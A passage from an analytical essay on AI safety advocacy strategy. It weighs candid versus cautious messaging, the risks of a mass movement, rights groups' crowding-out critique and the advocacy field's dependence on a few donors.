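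The firm gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them. The firm also found that participants in the first round supported the proposed rules, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This helps pragmatists, who can ask for such rules without first convincing anyone about extinction. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, yet most of them favored a binding international agreement, so an advocate could speak to them without accepting that the race must continue.

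These results conflict less than they seem to, because a lawmaker in a briefing has half an hour to ask questions, while a survey participant only reads a short text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that few studies have examined how people revise their views after hearing the arguments at length. For now, the evidence favors speaking candidly in private meetings and emphasizing concrete harms in mass campaigns.

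### Leicht's warning about a public movement

Leicht's best reply to the candor side came in September 2025, just before the MIRI book appeared. He argued that a mass movement would hurt both blunt and cautious organizations. Its members would join because they were worried about jobs or the environment, or disliked technology companies, and those concerns would gradually take over the movement. Opponents would call it fake, and officials might then discount the genuine public concern that had helped defeat the moratorium. Cautious organizations would also get the blame for what the movement's most extreme members did. He preferred narrow groups such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

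Much of this happened to Humans First. Within weeks of its launch, conservatives were calling it a front for liberal donors, and by summer it was concentrating on data centers. There was also guilt by association. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book.

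Supporters of a broad movement can reply that persuading elite institutions had already failed. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over a decade, and Vance still dismissed AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

Reaching ordinary people is at least possible. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million. But watching a video doesn't mean being persuaded by it. Hank Green, whose science channel made a sponsored episode for ControlAI, told reporters that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

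### The crowding-out critique

Groups that work on civil rights, discrimination and corporate power object to both sides. They argue that talk of extinction, and later of national security, draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch argues in a position paper that once somebody accepts that human extinction is possible, every other problem looks small. The group says this affects how institutions spend money, and cites OpenAI's grants since 2023 for research on keeping superhuman systems safe. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing AI camps had polarized policymakers just when civil rights needed more attention.

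They also think the focus suits the industry, because distant dangers let companies appear responsible without changing the products they sell now. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says AI companies insisted in 2023 that they were very worried about safety and wanted to be regulated, then turned against regulation once the politics allowed. The critics also see advantages for companies in a focus on security, such as government contracts, secrecy about test results and a foreign rival to cite against any rule.

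Safety advocates' best evidence against crowding out is an experiment with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants who read warnings of catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this result as a refutation of the critique, and the result does come close to refuting it for public opinion.

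Rights groups can answer that they were talking about institutions, and that an agency with a small budget and few duties has to choose between two concerns even if a person can hold both. Britain's institute ruled out work on bias when it adopted the word "security". Trump's order against state AI laws criticized Colorado's discrimination law, which the state then weakened, but not California's frontier AI law, and Bullock counted that choice as a minor win for AI safety.

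None of this shows that safety organizations caused the losses. The Trump administration opposed rules on discrimination for its own reasons and would probably have attacked Colorado's law even if no think tank had mentioned security. Safety organizations and rights groups also ended up as allies on federal preemption. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak national standard would work like a moratorium on state laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation fought the June 2026 draft on similar grounds, even though the draft was strong on frontier safety. The critique fits the March 2025 submissions to the White House much better than the campaigns of 2026.

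### Dependence on a few funders

Donors may decide which positions survive, whatever the merits of the arguments. The Center for AI Policy openly asked Congress for mandatory rules, and it closed when its usual donors stopped funding it. The Future of Life Institute, which has its own endowment, made some of the strongest demands of 2025. Two organizations are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if caution helped with fundraising. However, MIRI and ControlAI kept operating with blunt messages, so donors have not removed that position from the debate.

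The same concentration can make organizations follow one strategy. In *The Flood*, Leicht saw that by July 2026 a handful of advocacy groups had committed to blocking any immediate deal on preemption and holding together the huge coalition that beat the moratorium, betting that better terms would come. Donors who wanted political results had few credible groups to choose from, and their money made those groups more influential, which attracted more money. A politician who cared about frontier safety but would trade away some state laws had hardly anyone to turn to.

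Leicht's main example is the advertising campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation against Lori Trahan. The advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. None of them covered what the bill would do for frontier safety. Leicht admits that he liked the bill, and the group did discuss frontier safety in its public statements. Still, a voter who saw only the advertisements would not have learned that the group worried about catastrophic risk. Alliances with populists can therefore draw attention away from a risk, as the security framing can.

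Organizations that defend a joint strategy reply, reasonably, that Democrats are the most likely to write technology regulation, and that few of them will oppose unions, children's groups and public opinion for a narrow deal on frontier models. If so, splitting the money among many small groups would waste it. Leicht takes the argument seriously but thinks extra money achieves little once politicians are interested, as $19 million for Alex Bores seemed to show.

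Funding also affects how officials hear an argument. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior administration officials were tracking donations to the field and readily dismissed advice they could trace to its major funders. A moderate tone does not help much with officials who judge advice by who funded it.

Money from AI companies and their staff raises doubts beyond the dispute over Anthropic's election spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many safety advocates risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Leicht expects the next wave of donations to come from employees of frontier developers who grow rich when their companies go public. He wants them to support many competing groups, and the employees' opinions vary widely, from keeping the best models inside the companies to nationalizing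 the industry. But as long as they hold their shares, much of their wealth will depend on companies that a halt to frontier development would hurt.
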